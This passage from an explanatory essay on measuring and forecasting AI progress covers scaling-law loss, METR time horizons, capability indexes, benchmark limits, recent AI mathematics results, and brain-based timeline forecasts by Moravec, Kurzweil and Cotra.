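- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. Nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next, so no model can reach zero.
- A/N<sup>a</sup> is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D<sup>b</sup> is the extra loss that comes from the limited amount of text.

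Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to several hundred training runs and estimated a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. Because these exponents are small, progress requires large increases in computation. Doubling the number of parameters reduces the second term by only 21%, and doubling the text reduces the third by 18%. Computation is roughly proportional to N times D, so doubling both takes about four times as much.

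If a developer divides computation optimally between model size and training text, the gap between L and E shrinks in proportion to C<sup>−0.154</sup>, where C is training compute and the exponent is ab/(a + b). Ten times the computation removes about 30% of the gap. Lowering the gap from 0.4 to 0.3 multiplies the computation needed by about 6.5, lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 multiplies it by another 14, and lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 multiplies it by another 91. The exact multiples depend on the text and the fit.

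Under this formula, loss falls more and more slowly when training compute grows at a steady exponential rate. Fivefold growth a year would close about 22% of the remaining gap each year, so each year's reduction would be smaller than the last. Better methods can offset this slowdown, but they have to improve faster and faster for the fall in loss to speed up.

### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI's loss curve bent downwards in 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's loss record and argued that progress in prediction is key to understanding the advance of AI. OpenAI measured every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). Later models have gone below 0.8, and one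 at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics.

These differences are larger than they look. A model with a loss of 0.91 typically gives the correct next token a probability of 40%, and one with a loss of 0.76 gives it 47%. Because this advantage compounds with every token, the better model gives the actual text of a 100-token passage about three million times the probability that the weaker one does.

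In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and just under one at the later rate. The second line is based on less than a year of data. METR estimates a speed-up of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

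### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

The simplest explanation is a backlog of improvements. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. Loss started to improve again with GPT-5.3. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, says that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research bearing fruit at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the improvements it had collected and then used computing power that was already available. gw offers this as the default explanation, not as an established fact.

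If gw is right, the average over the whole record is a better guide than either line. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 to 0.76 in a little over four years, about 0.05 a year. If so, the fall should also slow once OpenAI has used up its delayed improvements. The next few models will test this prediction.

The bend could also come partly from how OpenAI measured loss. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Loss is an average per token. If a new tokenizer splits a passage into 90 tokens instead of 100, a model that predicts the passage as well as before has a loss 11% higher. An uncorrected change could have hidden real progress in 2024 and made the first line too flat. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

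The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the bend. The sample also contains only code, so adding code to the training text could lower the loss without making the model better at predicting anything else.

Anthropic's loss curve provides a partial check on OpenAI's. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, who also worked on the first scaling laws, published it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026. Each company tests its models on its own data, so only the slopes of the curves are comparable. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026 than before, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

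One company's tokenizer can't easily explain why the fall sped up at two companies that used different test data. The bend was smaller at the company without a long flat period, as gw's explanation predicts. Some real acceleration probably remains after allowing for the backlog, but sevenfold is a poor estimate of it.

### What loss leaves out

Kaplan's main objection to loss as a measure of progress is that it leaves out everything after pretraining. Developers next use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. This stage produced reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Kaplan found that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased models' capabilities while leaving their loss almost unchanged.

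oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well but score 22 points apart. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four models, yet both reasoning models score higher. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

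Kaplan adds that a developer can change its loss figure by changing how it trains the model or how the test is formatted. This matters because Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits for loss and other measures, and to cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan fears that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

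In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much AI progress is not reflected in loss. He used models that anyone can download, because outsiders can measure their loss. Among reasoning models with the same loss, index scores rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was about the same whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text. About half of the progress in these models therefore did not show up in their loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for the leading closed models.

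Loss also does not show which abilities will come next. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. But as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked about the chart, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### How METR fits the time horizon

METR's time horizon measures finished tasks instead of predictions. METR pays software engineers to attempt each task, usually about four times in all, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula:

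ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log<sub>2</sub>(t)

Here p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. A larger α means a more capable AI, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2<sup>α/β</sup> minutes.

If α is 3 and β is 0.5, the time horizon is 64 minutes. The same AI would succeed at 73% of 16-minute tasks and 27% of tasks that take a little over four hours. Setting p to 80% gives about 9 minutes, a seventh of the time horizon.

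METR does not use a model's release date when estimating that model's time horizon, so the straight line on its logarithmic chart of time horizons is a genuine finding. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute it.

They do dispute the assumption that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. In METR's data, tasks get hardly any harder for AI as their length increases from 2 minutes to 30, but they get steadily harder outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes in 2023, so the fast growth that followed included this easy stretch.

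### How firm the time-horizon trend is

The doubling time of the time horizon depends on the starting date. In its January 2026 revision, METR found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 131 days since 2023 and 196 since 2019. At 89 days, the time horizon grows 17-fold a year. Growth may have sped up, but shorter periods also contain fewer models, and METR did not retest the three oldest models.

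METR expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15, and it corrected 53 of the others. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, mostly because of these changes to the test.

The data are weakest for the longest tasks. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the length of the others. Experts estimated the lengths of 29% of all 228 tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models in the revision, METR estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729.

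Errors in these human times affect the estimated time horizons much more than the rate at which they grow. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be too low or too high by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. He could not test whether METR used stronger engineers on its harder tasks, which could also have distorted the doubling time.

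By January, METR's collection already had few tasks that the newest models could not do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) followed in November with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and concluded that capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. Timing four engineers on one task of that length would take about 160 hours of skilled labour, and a reliable estimate needs dozens of tasks.

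Open-ended tasks pose a different problem because no program can score them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model can therefore handle a week of programming and still fail at a much shorter task that requires judgment, so no single task length describes what it can do.

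### How a capability index works

Researchers can avoid timing people by combining existing benchmarks. They need several because each is informative for only a short time. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, had a best score of about 5% at its launch in July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%. Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models.

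The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins such tests together. Like METR's horizon, it belongs to item-response theory, a set of methods for estimating the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index that covers only mathematics. A model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

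p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−s(θ − b)</sup>)

where s measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With s at 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One more unit of ability raises this to 73%, two raise it to 88% and four to 98%.

The method works because some models took more than one test. Suppose an old model took an easy test, a new model took a hard one, and a model released between them took both. A researcher can use the middle model's two scores to work out how much harder the second test is, and then compare the old model with the new one, though they never took the same test.

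The units of these indexes are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its mathematics index to match the ECI, much as the Celsius scale sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. Under the index's formula, a ten-point gain always multiplies a model's odds of answering a given question correctly by the same factor, but it may not always add the same amount of useful ability. The choice of scale also affects the shape of the trend. Since late 2024, the best models have improved linearly on the ECI but exponentially on METR's measure of task length.

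A single score also hides differences between subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On Epoch AI's separate software engineering score, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164.

### The trend break of 2024

The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the top ECI score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models that do not reason. GPT-6 Astra came just over a year after GPT-5 and scored 16 points higher, so the faster rate has roughly held.

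Epoch AI tested the break by fitting eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the earlier scores and checking how well each predicted the next six months. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data are not enough to determine how fast progress will be.

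A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It tests whether a model can solve unusual machine-learning problems with no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for such conditions. The organization also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before the first reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best, so they are weak evidence of a similar speed-up in other kinds of work.

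The break was also less general than the line for the whole industry suggests. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running collection of comments, points out that only OpenAI's models clearly began improving faster in 2024, and that they then led the field for a while. Anthropic's began improving faster in late 2025. METR puts that acceleration at 1.9-fold since October 2025, though the cause is uncertain, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The industry line follows the best model at each date, whichever company made it, so it can bend because a single company has changed its methods.

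The breaks in loss and in the ECI do not match. The ECI began rising faster in 2024 while OpenAI's loss was flat, and when the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a break. In a research note of 5 December 2026, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use the working they write out in a long answer, so one model can score higher than another even if it predicts each token no better. They call this only a possible explanation, and Techkoll adds that METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. If they are right, loss and benchmark scores measure partly different abilities, and a break in one is poor evidence of a break in overall progress.

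### From scores to useful work

High scores do not guarantee useful work, partly because of reliability. An AI that succeeds half the time is helpful if a person can check each result quickly, but much less helpful if each task depends on the results of earlier ones. A job of ten sequential tasks succeeds about once in a thousand attempts when each task has a 50% chance of success, and about once in nine when each has an 80% chance. To finish the whole job 80% of the time, the AI would need to succeed about 98% of the time on each task.

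In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% success with data that OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of AI. For the same models, the horizons that forecasters derive from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of 1 September 2026, the derived horizon was 26.7 hours. By Naam's ratios, the internal figures were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

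The comparison is rough because the long horizons were converted from an index rather than measured by METR, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. A constant gap would mean only a delay, of about a year and a half if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the time horizon overstates both the level and the growth of useful ability.

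In software, one reason for the gap is that benchmarks usually run automatic tests on AI-written code, while a maintainer, the person responsible for a program, also wants a change to be readable, fit the rest of the code and do nothing unnecessary. In October 2026 the coding company Cognition launched *FrontierCode 2.0*, which grades changes on whether a maintainer would accept them into the program. In a comparison Anthropic published in November, its own Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%.

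Automatic tests can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks. Many of the tests OpenAI examined rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. Models had also seen some of the problems during training, which inflates scores.

Epoch AI tested models more directly by giving them its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each earned 65% of the available marks on average. The researchers say ordinary benchmarks overstate ability because they favour work that is easy to grade, their designers often calibrate them against older models instead of people, and developers sometimes train for them.

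*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the trial in November with six models. None met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, although their ECI scores are nearly the same. Two Claude models did as well as a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

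Epoch AI's tasks come from one small research organisation, and an average of 82% is close enough to the standard that later models could soon reach it. But two models with almost the same ECI score differed by 17 points on these tasks, so the ECI predicts performance on such work only loosely.

### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

Mathematical results from autumn 2026 make it hard to dismiss rising scores as a product of training for tests, because an open problem has no published answer to memorise. Live Science reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to find their solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and a computer has checked the proof. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture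 for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic version of the P ≠ NP question.

The October and November results both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. In mathematics, AI has done better than its test scores suggested, although critics of benchmarks have generally expected it to do worse outside its tests. FrontierMath's problems have known answers, so even a perfect score would not have shown that AI could solve problems that had been open for decades.

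Mathematical answers can also be checked without trusting whoever produced them, a feature that most of the other evidence suggests favours AI. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, about 9% of the roughly 4,000 it had given to an unreleased model, mostly with a single prompt. About 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer could check, and OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error.

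A 9% success rate is excellent when failures matter little and a checker can find the successes. A company that commissioned 4,000 business plans with the same success rate would have to pay experts to read all of them, and might not know for years which 9% were good.

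## Estimating when computers will match the brain

Nobody knows which benchmark score or loss corresponds to human-level AI, so trends in these measures do not give a date for it. The oldest method of estimating a date uses the human brain as the target. A forecaster estimates how many calculations the brain performs each second, then extends the trend in the price of computing to find when an affordable computer will perform as many. This gives a date only for the hardware, so to predict human-level AI the forecaster must also assume that suitable programs will be ready at about the same time.

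### Moravec and the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began making such estimates in the 1970s. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were already fast enough for human-level AI, and joked that the field was waiting for two Newtons and three Einsteins. As Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he disagreed after seeing how slowly those computers processed images. He compared switching operations in the brain and in computer circuits, and estimated that matching the brain would take 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second, a million times what AI researchers' machines could do.

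For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec based a new estimate on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it unusually well, and robot vision programs did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives a later version of the calculation:

1. The retina reports edges and movements at about a million points, roughly ten times a second.
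2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 10<sup>6</sup> × 10 × 100 = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions a second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 10<sup>14</sup>.

The last step, scaling from the retina to the whole brain, is the weakest. In 1988 Moravec scaled by the number of neurons and got 10<sup>13</sup>. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. But the 1998 essay puts the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by that ratio would give 10<sup>12</sup>, a hundredth of the estimate based on volume.

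Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> instructions a second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but had no separate measurement of that fraction. If the brain were a hundred times more powerful than Moravec estimated, one could just as easily suppose that Kasparov used a three-thousandth of it.

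In the 1980s Moravec expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second by about 2020 or 2030. Ten years later his target was 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second for $1,000, but his predicted date hardly changed because computing seemed to be getting cheaper faster. He estimated that computing power per dollar doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. He predicted that home computers would match the brain before 2030.

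### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Ray Kurzweil (2001) instead counted the connections between neurons. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection. The result, 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second, is 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023, and as much as all human brains combined around 2049.

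Kurzweil's dates for AI itself are later than his date for the hardware. O'Keefe asked him in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (2013) how long a working artificial brain would take, and he replied that he had "consistently said 2029". He puts the Singularity at 2045, when he expects people to merge with machines and multiply their intelligence a billionfold (*Machines of Loving Grace*, 2025).

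Kurzweil could set a high target and still predict an early date because he thought the growth rate was rising. In his account, each technology improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and another takes over. Integrated circuits, the technology Moore's law describes, were the fifth in the series, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace it.

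He explained the acceleration with two feedbacks. Better computers help engineers design the next ones, and people spend more on computing as it becomes more useful. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N its spending on them. Kurzweil assumed that computing power per dollar is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the total computing power in use, so

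growth of W per year = c × N × W

where c is a constant. If spending stays the same, W grows exponentially. If spending grows exponentially, so does the growth rate of W. He fitted a curve of this kind to 49 machines from the twentieth century, whose computing power per dollar had doubled every three years before 1950 and about every year by 2000.

Kurzweil's fitted curve implies that computing per dollar should be growing about 2.2-fold a year in 2026. Recent measurements for AI chips range from about 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold a year, so the acceleration did not continue. His equation leaves out diminishing returns, although the number of researchers needed to keep chip density doubling had already been rising for decades when he wrote.

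### How errors move the date

Kurzweil argued that the estimate of the brain's computing power does not have to be accurate, because an error of several orders of magnitude would shift the date by only a few years. Whether he is right depends on the growth rate. If matching the brain takes 1,000 times as much computation as a forecaster thought, computing has to improve by about ten more doublings. The delay would be about 20 years if price-performance doubles every two years, or four and a half years if effective compute grows tenfold every 18 months.

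| Growth rate | Delay from a 1,000-fold error | Time to grow by 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2 years (1.4× a year) | 20 years | 80 years |
| 2.5× a year | 7.5 years | 30 years |
| Tenfold every 18 months (4.6× a year) | 4.5 years | 18 years |
| 10.7× a year | 2.9 years | 11.7 years |

Fast growth makes errors in the target less important, but the last column shows how much the estimate then depends on the growth rate. Only the top row's growth rate could plausibly come from better hardware alone. The others also require more spending or better algorithms, so they apply to training a model once, not to the price of a home computer.

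### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, shifted the question from when computers could run a brain to when they could train one. In her 2020 *Draft report on AI timelines*, she asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose many copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

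Biology offers several ways to estimate how much computation such training would need. Cotra chose six and called them biological anchors. Epoch AI lists the median estimate for each anchor, which assumes 2020 methods, and the weight she gave each one.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
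| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

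Joseph Carlsmith estimated that the brain runs at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second, a figure Epoch AI also uses. At that rate, a brain would perform about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 32 years. Cotra set the lifetime anchor much higher, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, and partly because a very low figure would have implied that the largest game-playing programs of the time were already close to transformative.

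For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10<sup>21</sup> animals were alive at any time and that each had, on average, the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm.

The three neural-network anchors start from a model that does as much computation per second of experience as a brain. Cotra used scaling laws to estimate how many training examples a model of that size would need. She then had to guess how long each example would last, which she called the "effective horizon length". This is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better. A model that predicts text gets feedback after every word, but one that learns to run a company might have to wait years. The computation needed for training rises roughly in proportion to this length, and Cotra considered it her largest source of uncertainty.

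She then estimated when developers could afford each amount:

- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen a millionfold.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years.
- Spending on the largest training run rises quickly until 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the richest country's output.

Together, these assumptions give growth of about 2.5-fold a year from 2025. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor is close to 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude more, which growth at that rate would reach in 30 years. The full calculation put the probability of transformative AI at 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

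The median depends heavily on the inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists Cotra's own alternative medians, which range from 2040 with aggressive assumptions to 2090 with conservative ones. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when it uses price and spending figures from superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events. Asked directly, the median superforecaster gave 3.75%, so the superforecasters evidently did not believe the rest of the model.

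Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her personal median for transformative AI to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. AI had progressed faster than she expected, and she had become more optimistic about training with short horizons. She had also lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, which explains part of the ten-year shift.

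### Whether methods follow hardware

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that a computer as fast as a brain still needs a program, and that nobody can work out from biology how much computation an undiscovered program will use. He expected a change of method too large to count as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares this change to the invention of the aeroplane, which nobody could build in 1900 but engineers could by 1920.

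*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* restates the objection in terms of how errors combine. The product of five guesses, each off by a factor of about two, will typically be off by less than a factor of five, because some errors cancel. But if one guess has no connection to the quantity being estimated, careful work on the others won't make the answer reliable. Nematodes account for over 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor, and the amount of computing each nematode did has no obvious bearing on how humans evolved.

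Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so removing them barely changes Cotra's median. The median therefore depends little on the nematode estimate, but this does not show that the anchors in the middle measure the right thing.

Kurzweil had accepted part of Yudkowsky's point 20 years earlier, when he called brain-level hardware "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the method to come from copying the brain, using microscopic robots that would scan it from inside by about 2030. Moravec relied more on history. Computers became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI research groups each had less money and bought ever cheaper machines, so their programs still ran at about a million instructions a second. From 1990 the speed available to AI programs doubled every year. Soon programs that learned from examples were reading print and recognising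 speech, and robots were driving long distances on roads.

Epoch AI finds the same pattern in deep learning, the approach behind today's models. Researchers had proposed many of its algorithms decades before computers became fast enough to make them competitive. Given this history, sufficient hardware is unlikely to exist for long before researchers find a method to use it. The history doesn't show how much hardware is sufficient, which is what the anchors are meant to estimate.

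Yudkowsky also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones sooner. Cotra's question partly allows for this because it is about when one giant model could be trained by brute force, a date Epoch AI describes as a "soft upper bound". A central estimate for one route to transformative AI should be later than one for all routes together.

### The forecasts in 2026

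Moravec's hardware date was close. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale for $999 in January 2025, peaks at just over 10<sup>14</sup> 16-bit operations a second. That matches his target for home computers five years early, though a graphics card reaches its peak only on work that splits into many parallel pieces. Kurzweil's hardware date was too early. The same card is about 180 times too slow for his target with 16-bit numbers, and about 20 times too slow with 4-bit ones.

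Moravec was wrong about why the price of a home computer would matter. In 1998 he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available, and concluded that AI would have to wait for cheap hardware. Developers now spend far more than that on a single training run because they can copy the trained model as often as they like. Moravec described this advantage in the same essay, where he expected large factory computers to train programs for many cheaper robots, but he did not apply it to cost.

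Cotra's inputs are easier to check than her anchors.

| Input | Cotra's assumption | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 1.3× a year | 1.3–1.5× a year |
| Spending on computation | Rapid rise to 2025, then 1.4× a year | about 2.5× a year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3–1.4× a year | about 3× a year |
| Effective compute | about 2.5× a year after 2025 | 10–12× a year |

Alexander judges that Cotra came close on prices and spending, though she left out the growing length of training runs. Her largest error was in algorithms. She relied mainly on OpenAI's image-recognition study, which found a halving time of roughly 16 months. She lengthened this to two or three years because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at transformative AI. Even the original rate, about 1.7-fold a year, would have been far too low. Cotra had warned that she spent less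 time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

Estimates of algorithmic progress still vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every six to eight months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which includes improvements made after pretraining, finds that the computation needed fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025.

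If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, as Alexander says it has, it would rise by twelve orders of magnitude in under 12 years instead of 30, which moves Cotra's forecast from 2050 to about 2032. Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model added the effect of AI on AI research. John Crox's more detailed correction of that model, *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), moves its date for automating the whole economy from 2040 to about 2030. Alexander attributes the change to Epoch AI's growth figures, but in Crox's calculation those figures alone bring the date only to late 2034. The rest of the change depends on Crox's guess that AI could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks in late 2024, which he says is hard to support with evidence.

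Developers have passed only the lowest of Cotra's anchors. If algorithms improved threefold a year after 2020, the 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP used to train Grok 4 in 2025 are equivalent to about 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP with 2020 methods. That is ten times the lifetime anchor and a thousandth of the short-horizon anchor. Grok 4 did not cause a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which counts against the lifetime anchor, but Cotra had given that anchor a weight of only 5%.

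Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor has failed as well, because AI can already do tasks much longer than a few seconds without being transformative. But he confuses METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a finished model can complete, with Cotra's effective horizon length, which describes how long a model in training waits for feedback. Models that learned largely by predicting one token at a time can now finish programming tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. This suggests that short-horizon training produces longer-term abilities more readily than Cotra assumed in 2020, which would favour the short-horizon anchor.

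The critics disagree about whether reasoning models were the change of method that Yudkowsky predicted. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* says they were, because developers could now improve results by letting a model work longer on each answer. It estimates that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation took about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander considers the change too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. The change did alter how much ability a given amount of training compute produces, which Cotra's model handles only as gradual algorithmic progress. But reasoning models are still large neural networks trained with enormous amounts of compute, as Cotra expected, so they are a weak example of a new paradigm.

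Alexander says a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, and *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* says that Cotra was wrong and Yudkowsky was right. Both compare her forecast with newer forecasts, because transformative AI had not arrived by December 2026. Kurzweil's date of 2029 is also still possible. If human-level AI arrives that year, he will have been right about the date even though he overestimated the growth in computing per dollar and expected engineers to copy the brain.

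## How far a technology trend can be extrapolated

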